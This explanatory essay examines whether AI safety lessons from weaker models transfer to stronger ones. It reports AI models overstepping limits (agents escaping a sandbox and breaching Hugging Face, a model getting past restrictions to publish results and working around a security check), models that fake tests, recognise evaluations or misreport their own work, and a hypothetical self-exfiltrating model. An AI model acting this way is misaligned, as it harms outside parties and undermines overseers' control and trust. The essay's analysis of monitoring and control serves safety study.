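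Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who had talked to him a few days earlier said he now considered a slow takeoff only 40% likely. This is second-hand, and it doesn't necessarily mean he now expects a single jump, because progress could go through all the same steps in less time.

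### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky published his fullest statement of the objection, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, in June 2022. He argued that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because failing that try would kill everyone. He expected people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure.

He accepted that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill them. But he argued that they cannot train an AI by letting it do something lethal and then correcting it, so all the training that shapes its aims must happen while mistakes are survivable. Those aims must then hold when a mistake could be lethal.

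Yudkowsky gave several reasons why lessons from weaker models might not hold for much stronger ones. Some faults may not appear in weak systems, and others may return after developers have apparently fixed them. For example, suppose that a superintelligent system would have 21 alignment problems, and that deliberate deception is the 11th to appear as systems improve. Developers would meet the last ten only after their systems had begun to hide things from them. Yudkowsky did not know where deception would come in the order, but he thought the middle was a reasonable guess.

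Researchers can try to produce later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they foresaw every dangerous problem, reproduced each one in the right form and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. Some situations are especially hard to reproduce. A weak model in a game can "overthrow" a pretend operator, but it has never had a real opportunity to take control and known that it would succeed. Yudkowsky expected that training a model not to overthrow the operator in the game would produce a patch that a much smarter system would break.

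In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares explained why he thought an AI's abilities would outlast its alignment. He imagined a company called OpenMind that uses many games and simulations to train its AI to follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, and avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The AI also gives good answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and psychology. It still reasons well, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives people when this is useful.

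Soares thought that many kinds of training would push an AI towards accurate reasoning, because false beliefs lead to failures, but that nothing equally strong would push it towards the aims its developers wanted. If an engineer misunderstands steel, the bridge falls down, but nothing about the steel will reveal that the engineer wants to build the bridge in the wrong place. Soares compared this to evolution, which gave people an appetite for sex because it led to children. People became intelligent enough to understand the connection, but they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

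He called the moment when an AI's ability quickly outpaces its alignment a "sharp left turn". This doesn't require the AI to rewrite its own software, since people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains. There is also a case that alignment generalises further than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both arguments and suggests that the disagreement depends partly on how much people supervise an AI and how much it acts alone. Even so, its author was mostly pessimistic.

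Soares's argument is hard to test because he expected models to behave well before the sharp left turn. He acknowledged that this was inconvenient. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he couldn't say exactly what those thresholds were. A developer therefore won't persuade him by showing him a well-behaved model, though such a model isn't evidence for his view either.

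Yudkowsky and Soares put the objection in its simplest form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage from its online supplement, reproduced by a reader of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that people have to align an AI "Before" it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment has to carry over to "After", when it is. This is true however gradual progress is, just as a climber who raises a rope by one centimetre a day still has a first day on which a fall would be fatal.

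Even if AI becomes fatal at some level of capability, the first fatal system need not be very different from the last safe one. The *non-review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp line between superintelligent AI and everything before it. In their story, an AI called Sable acquires its own goals at a particular moment while working on difficult mathematics problems. They also think an AI is either too weak to contribute much to alignment research or too dangerous to trust with it, which leaves out systems that are both useful and safe enough to trust.

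One reader thought there might be a warning first, because an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to replace it. But the reader thought that an AI with a 95% chance would be in a new situation, and that its behaviour could not be inferred from a weaker AI's failed attempts.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022) answered *AGI Ruin* on 19 June with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought there was a good chance AI would permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thought no existing alignment plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision, and he agreed that there would be a first critical try.

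He complained that Yudkowsky often confused this with a different claim, that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". This is slightly unfair to *AGI Ruin*, which explicitly says people can learn from weaker systems. But if, as Yudkowsky expected, most of the important problems appear late and solutions to the early ones then break, what people learn from weaker systems won't be much use.

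Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot from weaker models. They already had small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and they could not yet meet existing standards for understanding a network's internal workings. He expected developers to keep training their systems as those systems gradually became more capable, so he saw no reason why anyone would train a weak system and then count on its alignment surviving a huge increase in intelligence.

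He also doubted that AI systems would hide their abilities for long. Training favours models that do impressive things, so it tends to select against a model that holds back. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machines. This argument works better for hidden abilities than for hidden aims, because a model can do excellent work while waiting for a chance to act on different aims.

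Christiano replied to the worry about aims by proposing to study deception early, before systems are capable enough to make it catastrophic. In a conversation with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture that December, he said he was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory. If deceptive systems proved to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study those too. For example, they could build an AI that gets caught whenever it tries to cheat, then improve it until it is capable of disabling its overseer. If it stops cheating as it improves and then suddenly disables the overseer, they will have seen the dangerous change on a small scale.

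He recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. If a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand a harmless model first. He admitted that a method that relies on human judges might work on every system up to human level and fail only on more capable ones.

Christiano preferred to compare training with animal breeding rather than with evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that if people had been bred to be friendly and accept correction, they would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability. Breeding might stop working far beyond that range. This is more hopeful than Soares's condom example, but it is only an analogy, and Christiano called the conclusion tentative.

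Christiano made a concession that is awkward for OpenAI. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us'" to solve it until too late. People usually solve technical problems by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it, but customers have no reason to complain about a model that does everything they ask, even if it would behave differently with more power. A company can therefore learn from its products and still miss the problem that Christiano and Yudkowsky both worried about.

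By 2022 they agreed that there would be a first critical try and that experiments on weaker systems could be informative. They disagreed about whether the dangerous faults would show up early in a recognisable form, and whether a fix for the early form would work on the later one. The time between the two forms also matters. Christiano thought AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years, with "a real chance that it's months". If it took only months, a lesson that took researchers two years to learn would come too late, even if it transferred perfectly.

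### Thirty releases without a catastrophe

A developer might respond to all this by pointing to its record. Suppose that it has released 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same independent risk $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{30}$. A standard 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would give a record this good only 5% of the time:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

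The real risk might be much lower, even zero, but 30 good results cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in ten. The developer would need 299 releases without a catastrophe to lower the bound to 1%.

This calculation also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. If the first 30 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned, we can learn almost nothing about the 31st from their record.

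A different calculation shows more clearly what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a developer's alignment methods are either sound or shallow, and that at first each is equally likely. Sound methods never fail. Shallow ones will fail badly in a powerful model, and in each weaker model they have a probability $q$ of producing some visible sign of this. After 30 models without such a sign, the probability that the methods are shallow is

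$$\frac{(1-q)^{30}}{1 + (1-q)^{30}}$$

If $q$ is 10%, the probability is about 4%, and the developer has good reason to feel reassured. If $q$ is 1%, the probability is still 43%. If shallow methods never become apparent in weak models, it stays at 50%, no matter how many models the developer releases. Christiano's view implies that $q$ is fairly high, at least if researchers look for the right signs. Soares's view implies that $q$ is close to zero.

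Real developers don't have such a tidy record. OpenAI's models have flattered users and misreported their own work, and OpenAI has learned from some of these failures. It is much harder to say whether the failures are early signs of the dangerous fault or ordinary defects.

### One small step at a time

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* contains a good short defence of the gradual view. The defence is that developers only have to get from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, revising their methods along the way, so the methods used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. Companies were already using AI heavily in AI research, but the sharp gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected had not arrived.

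Others in the discussion were not reassured. One thought it was too early to expect such a gain, because people still had to direct most of the research. Another suggested that danger might behave like the function

$$\text{danger} = \max(0, x)$$

where $x$ starts at −50 and rises by one each month. Anyone who watched only for harm would see nothing for just over four years, even though $x$ had risen steadily the whole time. In this person's story, one model after another seems harmless. Then a model only slightly better than the last one fakes its test results, interferes with the training of its successors and copies itself out of the company's control.

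The example is invented, but it shows how small steps in ability could lead to a sudden change in danger. It also suggests that developers should measure $x$ rather than wait for harm. They can test a model's ability to fake results or break out of a computer system before it has any reason to try. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

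In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained models to reason about a set of principles against such behaviour. This reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across tests that differed from the training.

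But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this made them behave better. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests. In an experimental training run, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

To see why this is a problem, imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks a situation is real, but only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction $a$ of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

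$$10\% \times (1-a) + 1\% \times a$$

Researchers would measure a misbehavior rate of 9.8% at 2% awareness, 8.1% at 20.6%, and 1.9% at 90%. The model would appear to have become five times safer, although it still misbehaved in 10% of real cases.

This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He warned in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently aware AI could choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, and here greater ability made a current testing method less trustworthy. The evidence doesn't show that the models had a long-term plan. A model might recognise a test simply because the situation looks artificial, and then do what it has learned to do in tests.

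The study also supports Christiano, because researchers found the problem in a model too weak to do much harm with it, where they could measure it and look for a remedy. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI later did, may help because real conversations should look less like tests. But some of this evidence depends on models writing down their suspicions, which they may not always do.

One participant in the 2026 discussion raised the same worry, arguing that Anthropic's methods for detecting a misaligned model relied heavily on the model being unable to hide its misalignment, and that this assumption was becoming less reliable. The participant also thought Anthropic's published assessments gave less assurance with each recent model. If so, Anthropic's knowledge of its models is getting worse as they improve, when it should be getting better if every release makes the next one safer.

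### Do safety methods work on larger models?

A more ordinary way to test transfer is to apply the same method to models of different sizes. *EOPSA* (2026) applied a safety training method to two versions of Qwen3, an openly available model. Average scores on four safety tests rose from 79.6% to 99.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 74.0% to 99.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Scores on reasoning tests changed by about half a percentage point or less, but the smaller model refused 6.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

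This is good news for anyone who hopes to reuse a method. But the researchers trained each model separately, so they showed only that the method worked both times. They did not make an aligned model much more capable and check whether it stayed aligned. Christiano would say that the method is what matters, because developers can keep repeating the training. Yudkowsky would ask whether it still works the first time developers use it on a model that could defeat them.

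Size alone does not seem to protect much against harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters in settings where harmful behaviour could earn reward. In one setting, larger chat models did little harm. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training did a lot, but chat models of the same size did little or none, so the protection came from the safety training.

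Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and safety training makes the model seldom try harmful behaviour. This may not last in much larger training runs, because even very rare behaviour is likely to turn up in enough attempts. The effect of safety training also depended on how the researchers designed the setting.

*aiXamine* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing different sizes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. A model seemed to need a minimum size to learn complicated safety behaviour, but above that size, its alignment training mattered most. Two groups of developers could start from the same model and get very different results. This supports Christiano's point that people can shape what training produces.

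Trends can reverse from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, using a scale on which higher scores are worse. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model scored worse than the smaller Flash model (1.94 versus 1.71), but in the 3.0 generation Pro scored better (1.46 versus 1.53). Someone who had studied only the 2.5 models might have concluded that larger models flatter people more, which was not true of the 3.0 models. Both models had improved, possibly because Google changed its training, but outsiders could not confirm the cause.

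There is also evidence that safety training can be shallow in roughly the way Soares feared. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ten harmful training examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Other work in the review found that safety training often changed only the first few tokens of a model's answer. Such a model has learned to begin a refusal but may have learned much less about why it should refuse. Both findings concern deliberate attacks or retraining, so they don't show that alignment will fail whenever a model becomes more capable.

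*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also found that most studies of safety and model size compare only two to five sizes, or mix models from different families. Many stop at 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3, and the studies define safety in different ways. In a better test, researchers would settle on a method using a weak model, predict how well it would work on much stronger ones, and then apply it to them unchanged. If the predictions held over several generations, Christiano's side would have much stronger evidence. If they failed, researchers would find out while they could still switch the models off.

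## What if training and testing can themselves do serious harm?

Researchers can learn from a model that misbehaves only if they can stop it before it does serious damage. Rehearsal is attractive because its failures should do little harm. The program that steered its boat in circles, for example, wasted only some of OpenAI's computing time. But in July 2026, during a test inside OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into another company's computer systems.

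### New technologies as experiments on society

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little practical experience of it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have learned little from this about storing the waste for up to 10,000 years. By 2026, AI developers similarly had years of experience with chatbots but very little with agents that work alone for days.

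David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. One response to this problem is to get better at predicting the effects. Another, which van de Poel traces partly to Karl Popper, is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. The second approach is very close to iterative deployment, and van de Poel agrees with OpenAI that prediction has limits. But he thinks anyone who experiments on society has to meet certain conditions.

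Van de Poel adapted these conditions from codes for medical research, such as the Nuremberg Code. Informed consent was difficult to adapt because nobody can identify everyone a new technology might harm, and the information those people need may not exist yet. Also, if all of them had to agree, one person could block something that greatly benefits everyone else. He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. To prevent a majority from sacrificing a few people, he adds that those affected should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

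Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions. He does not intend them as a checklist, and a strong enough moral reason can override any of them. One is that people must be able to stop the experiment. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes considers this ability part of what makes something an experiment. The *Editors’ Overview* of a collection on the subject describes Schiaffonati's distinction between control that relies on anticipating problems and control that people exercise after a technology has entered society. Sandboxing an AI agent (restricting its access to anything outside its computing environment) is the first kind of control, and watching the agent and interrupting it is the second.

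### The conditions at three stages

The conditions look quite different for a model in training, in use by the developer's own staff, and in public use:

| Condition | Training and testing | Internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try safer ways to learn first | Smaller models and shorter runs | Simulated tasks | Trials with staff and invited testers |
| Contain the harm | Strong, if the sandbox works | Weaker, since practical work needs real files and accounts | Weak, since users connect the model to their own systems |
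| Monitor the effects | Developers can record everything | Developers can record everything, at some cost to employees' privacy | Possible on a hosted service, though outsiders see little |
| Be able to stop | End the run | Withdraw access from staff | Switch off the service, if nobody has published the weights |
| Grow in small steps | Increase the size of runs gradually | Add a few teams at a time | Begin with selected customers |
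| Avoid dependence | Fairly easy | Harder once staff rely on the model | Hardest, since customers build products on it |
| Inform people and let them withdraw | Outsiders may not know about the run | Staff know, but may find it hard to refuse | Users can leave, but other people affected cannot |
| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Deleting the model does not undo what it did outside | Staff can restore some files from copies | Often impossible to trace everyone affected |

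Most of the remaining conditions matter most when the public uses a model. For example, van de Poel wants extra protection for vulnerable people, but users who took personal advice from the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 had no such protection. He also requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit. Developers can make that case more easily for a useful product than for a training run, which benefits outsiders only later, if at all.

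Training is strongest on containment and weakest on consent. Ordinary laboratory experiments go ahead without public approval because they involve nobody outside the laboratory. That reasoning holds for training as long as the sandbox works. If a model gets out, outsiders become subjects of an experiment they had no chance to refuse or influence, and unlike ChatGPT users, they don't know the model exists.

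### A result that OpenAI could not take back

Before July, OpenAI had already had trouble with the long-running model it was testing among its own staff. In one task the model had to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI reported that the model took an hour to get past the restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up.

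OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the idea, including one by a model from Anthropic. OpenAI reported no harm from this, and the other participants gained a useful idea. But closing the submission could not undo the disclosure, and the same would have been true if the model's submission had contained a stolen password.

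In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions, since a series can be unacceptable even if each action in it seems fine. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

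This was a fairly responsible experiment by van de Poel's conditions. Only a limited group had access, and the company monitored the experiment and stopped it. Containment failed, but the failure was small enough to learn from. One of the minor cases raises a question about consent, because the model tried to reach computing resources belonging to other employees, who had not asked it to do anything. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies van de Poel's framework to employees, notes that technologies often affect people outside the uses their designers intended.

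OpenAI published this account on 20 July. By then it had restored limited access, and it wrote that it had since seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in this model's internal use. Other safeguards had already failed in a separate set of tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test the full extent of their abilities. They got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

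Withholding a product could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during a test. Developers run such tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and tests of how much damage it could do are most informative with its safeguards off. The tests therefore become more necessary and more dangerous as models become more capable. The argument that developers should find a model's faults in the laboratory before they reach the public works only if the laboratory can contain the model.

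OpenAI's rules had mostly treated release as the dangerous step. Its *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" ability in a dangerous area. Only models that reached the "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development. As of July, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

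Better monitoring might have made a large difference. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, apparently plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI designed the system after studying this attack, so the replay is weak evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

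### Two pauses and a withheld model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped some research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models were also riskier to build and test inside the company. Monitoring now used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate output. Human-feedback training had needed very little computing power compared with training GPT-3 itself, but keeping a capable agent under control now needed a significant amount.

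OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began releasing it two days later, with stronger safeguards.

On 20 September another research model got limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

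The delay was worrying because in August OpenAI had set a rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. Responders had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. The incident meets van de Poel's monitoring condition much better than the July attack did, but OpenAI still could not reliably stop an experiment it knew was going wrong.

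OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November the company introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room refuses the job's requests for further output, so it doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. A monitoring model can give the instruction, which should help when the people on duty are confused. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job.

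During the September pause, news emerged that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He also warned that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they behave in groups. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. He added that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared might not remove its cause.

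Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI finished within nine months. Withholding the model protects customers who might have given it access to their files and accounts, but it protects companies like Hugging Face much less if OpenAI's staff keep testing the model.

### Christiano joins the board

On 9 September, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit, and its Safety and Security Committee. In 2016 he had described aligning powerful RL systems as a problem people should prepare for. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but presented these figures as subjective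 beliefs rather than the output of a precise model.

If the risk stayed at 4% a year, the total over three years would be

$$1 - 0.96^3 \approx 11.5\%$$

His figure of 15% therefore implies that the risk rises, to an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

He had two main reasons. First, AI might soon be able to do all the research that improves AI, and each improvement would then provide more and better researchers. He thought algorithms might improve more in the six months after that point than they had in the previous nine years or so. Second, developers still trained agents to maximize reward, as the company in his 2016 essay did. He had long thought that this could in theory lead agents to seek power and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents showed that the danger was more than theoretical.

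All of this could happen before anyone released a model, since a developer would run its automated researchers on its own computers. A policy of learning from each release would then be too slow, because the model might improve through many versions between releases. Christiano's 2018 case for gradual progress relied partly on each advance reaching many users before the next one arrived.

Joining the board does not mean he accepted OpenAI's argument for releasing models. He said the move neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence. He wanted the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

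### "The time for trial and error is over"

David Robinson drew a different conclusion and resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. The Atlantic published his essay about resigning on 3 October, and The Business Times took its headline, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, from the essay's best-known line.

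Robinson, who had helped run the company's safety work, objected to iterative deployment, which he described as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted developers to do more safety research before building more capable systems, and to give those systems safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He said the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. Bostrom had also rejected trial and error in 2002, long before such systems existed.

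An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. The pauses support the claim about slowing down, but the claim about safe management is hard to accept so soon after OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July and took hours to stop a run in September.

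Robinson's comparison also has its limits. Aviation did become safe partly because people studied crashes, but regulators could ground aircraft, and investigators published what had gone wrong. Passengers were also better placed than Hugging Face because they had chosen to take the risk.

### What a safety case has to show

Five days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI announced that it was working towards safety cases, a practice from those industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use such arguments in decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

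OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a run, and incident investigations. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

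A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. For instance, OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
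- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning. Apollo's own work on models that recognise tests had exposed this weakness a year earlier.

Laying out the argument like this also shows how doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on four claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the developer should be only about 81% sure of the conclusion, since $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. That might be enough for a small experiment in a sealed laboratory, but it would be far too low for a first critical try.

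An engineer can argue that a new aircraft is safe partly because many similar aircraft have flown. Under van de Poel's definition, a technology is experimental when people lack this kind of record. The developer of a much more capable model has to argue from weaker models, so its safety case still depends on whether evidence from those models applies to the new one, though the developer does have to put its answer in writing.

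By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). It is hard to tell how demanding these safety cases are. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had considered a full safety case a goal, so either it made quick progress or it now used the term for simpler documents.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the whole process. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes without live internet access. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. It has to pass a safety review before each move.

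During training, OpenAI knows least about whether a model is aligned, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Employees may later give the model access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. It also has its strongest models try to escape from the research environment, to find gaps before another model does.

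This corrects the main fault in the earlier rules, since training and internal use now have safeguards. It also follows several of van de Poel's conditions fairly closely, especially containment, monitoring and small steps. It still doesn't meet his condition about democratic approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, with oversight from the committee Christiano joined, but both belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

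In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI signed agreements for four independent evaluators (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its alignment work and safeguards. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, saying that the resulting access is much narrower than promised. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence.

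Governments may also intervene. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. But a court, unlike a voluntary assessor, can compel a company to produce records.

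### Has OpenAI abandoned iterative deployment?

OpenAI still uses iterative deployment, but with added conditions. It released Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. It still expects use to reveal faults that tests miss, as happened with the long-running model. Most of its new safeguards themselves came from trial and error. OpenAI widened its monitoring after the July attack and added Control Room after the run that nobody could stop promptly.

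The larger change is that OpenAI now has to make a safety case before it continues, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least on paper. In 2025 it presented releases as a source of safety, and Brundage feared that anyone who wanted to delay a model would have to prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI also now accepts that an experiment can be dangerous before release, a risk it largely left out when it earlier contrasted the laboratory with the real world.

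On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. They argued that even an aligned system might be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold in a series, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. To cross the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

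OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its perplexity is

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

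The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing in September without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards, which is the problem Christiano had described in 2016. Other laboratories cannot fully check OpenAI either. OpenAI published its models' perplexity to help create a common measure, but the figures came from its internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that outsiders could not verify them.
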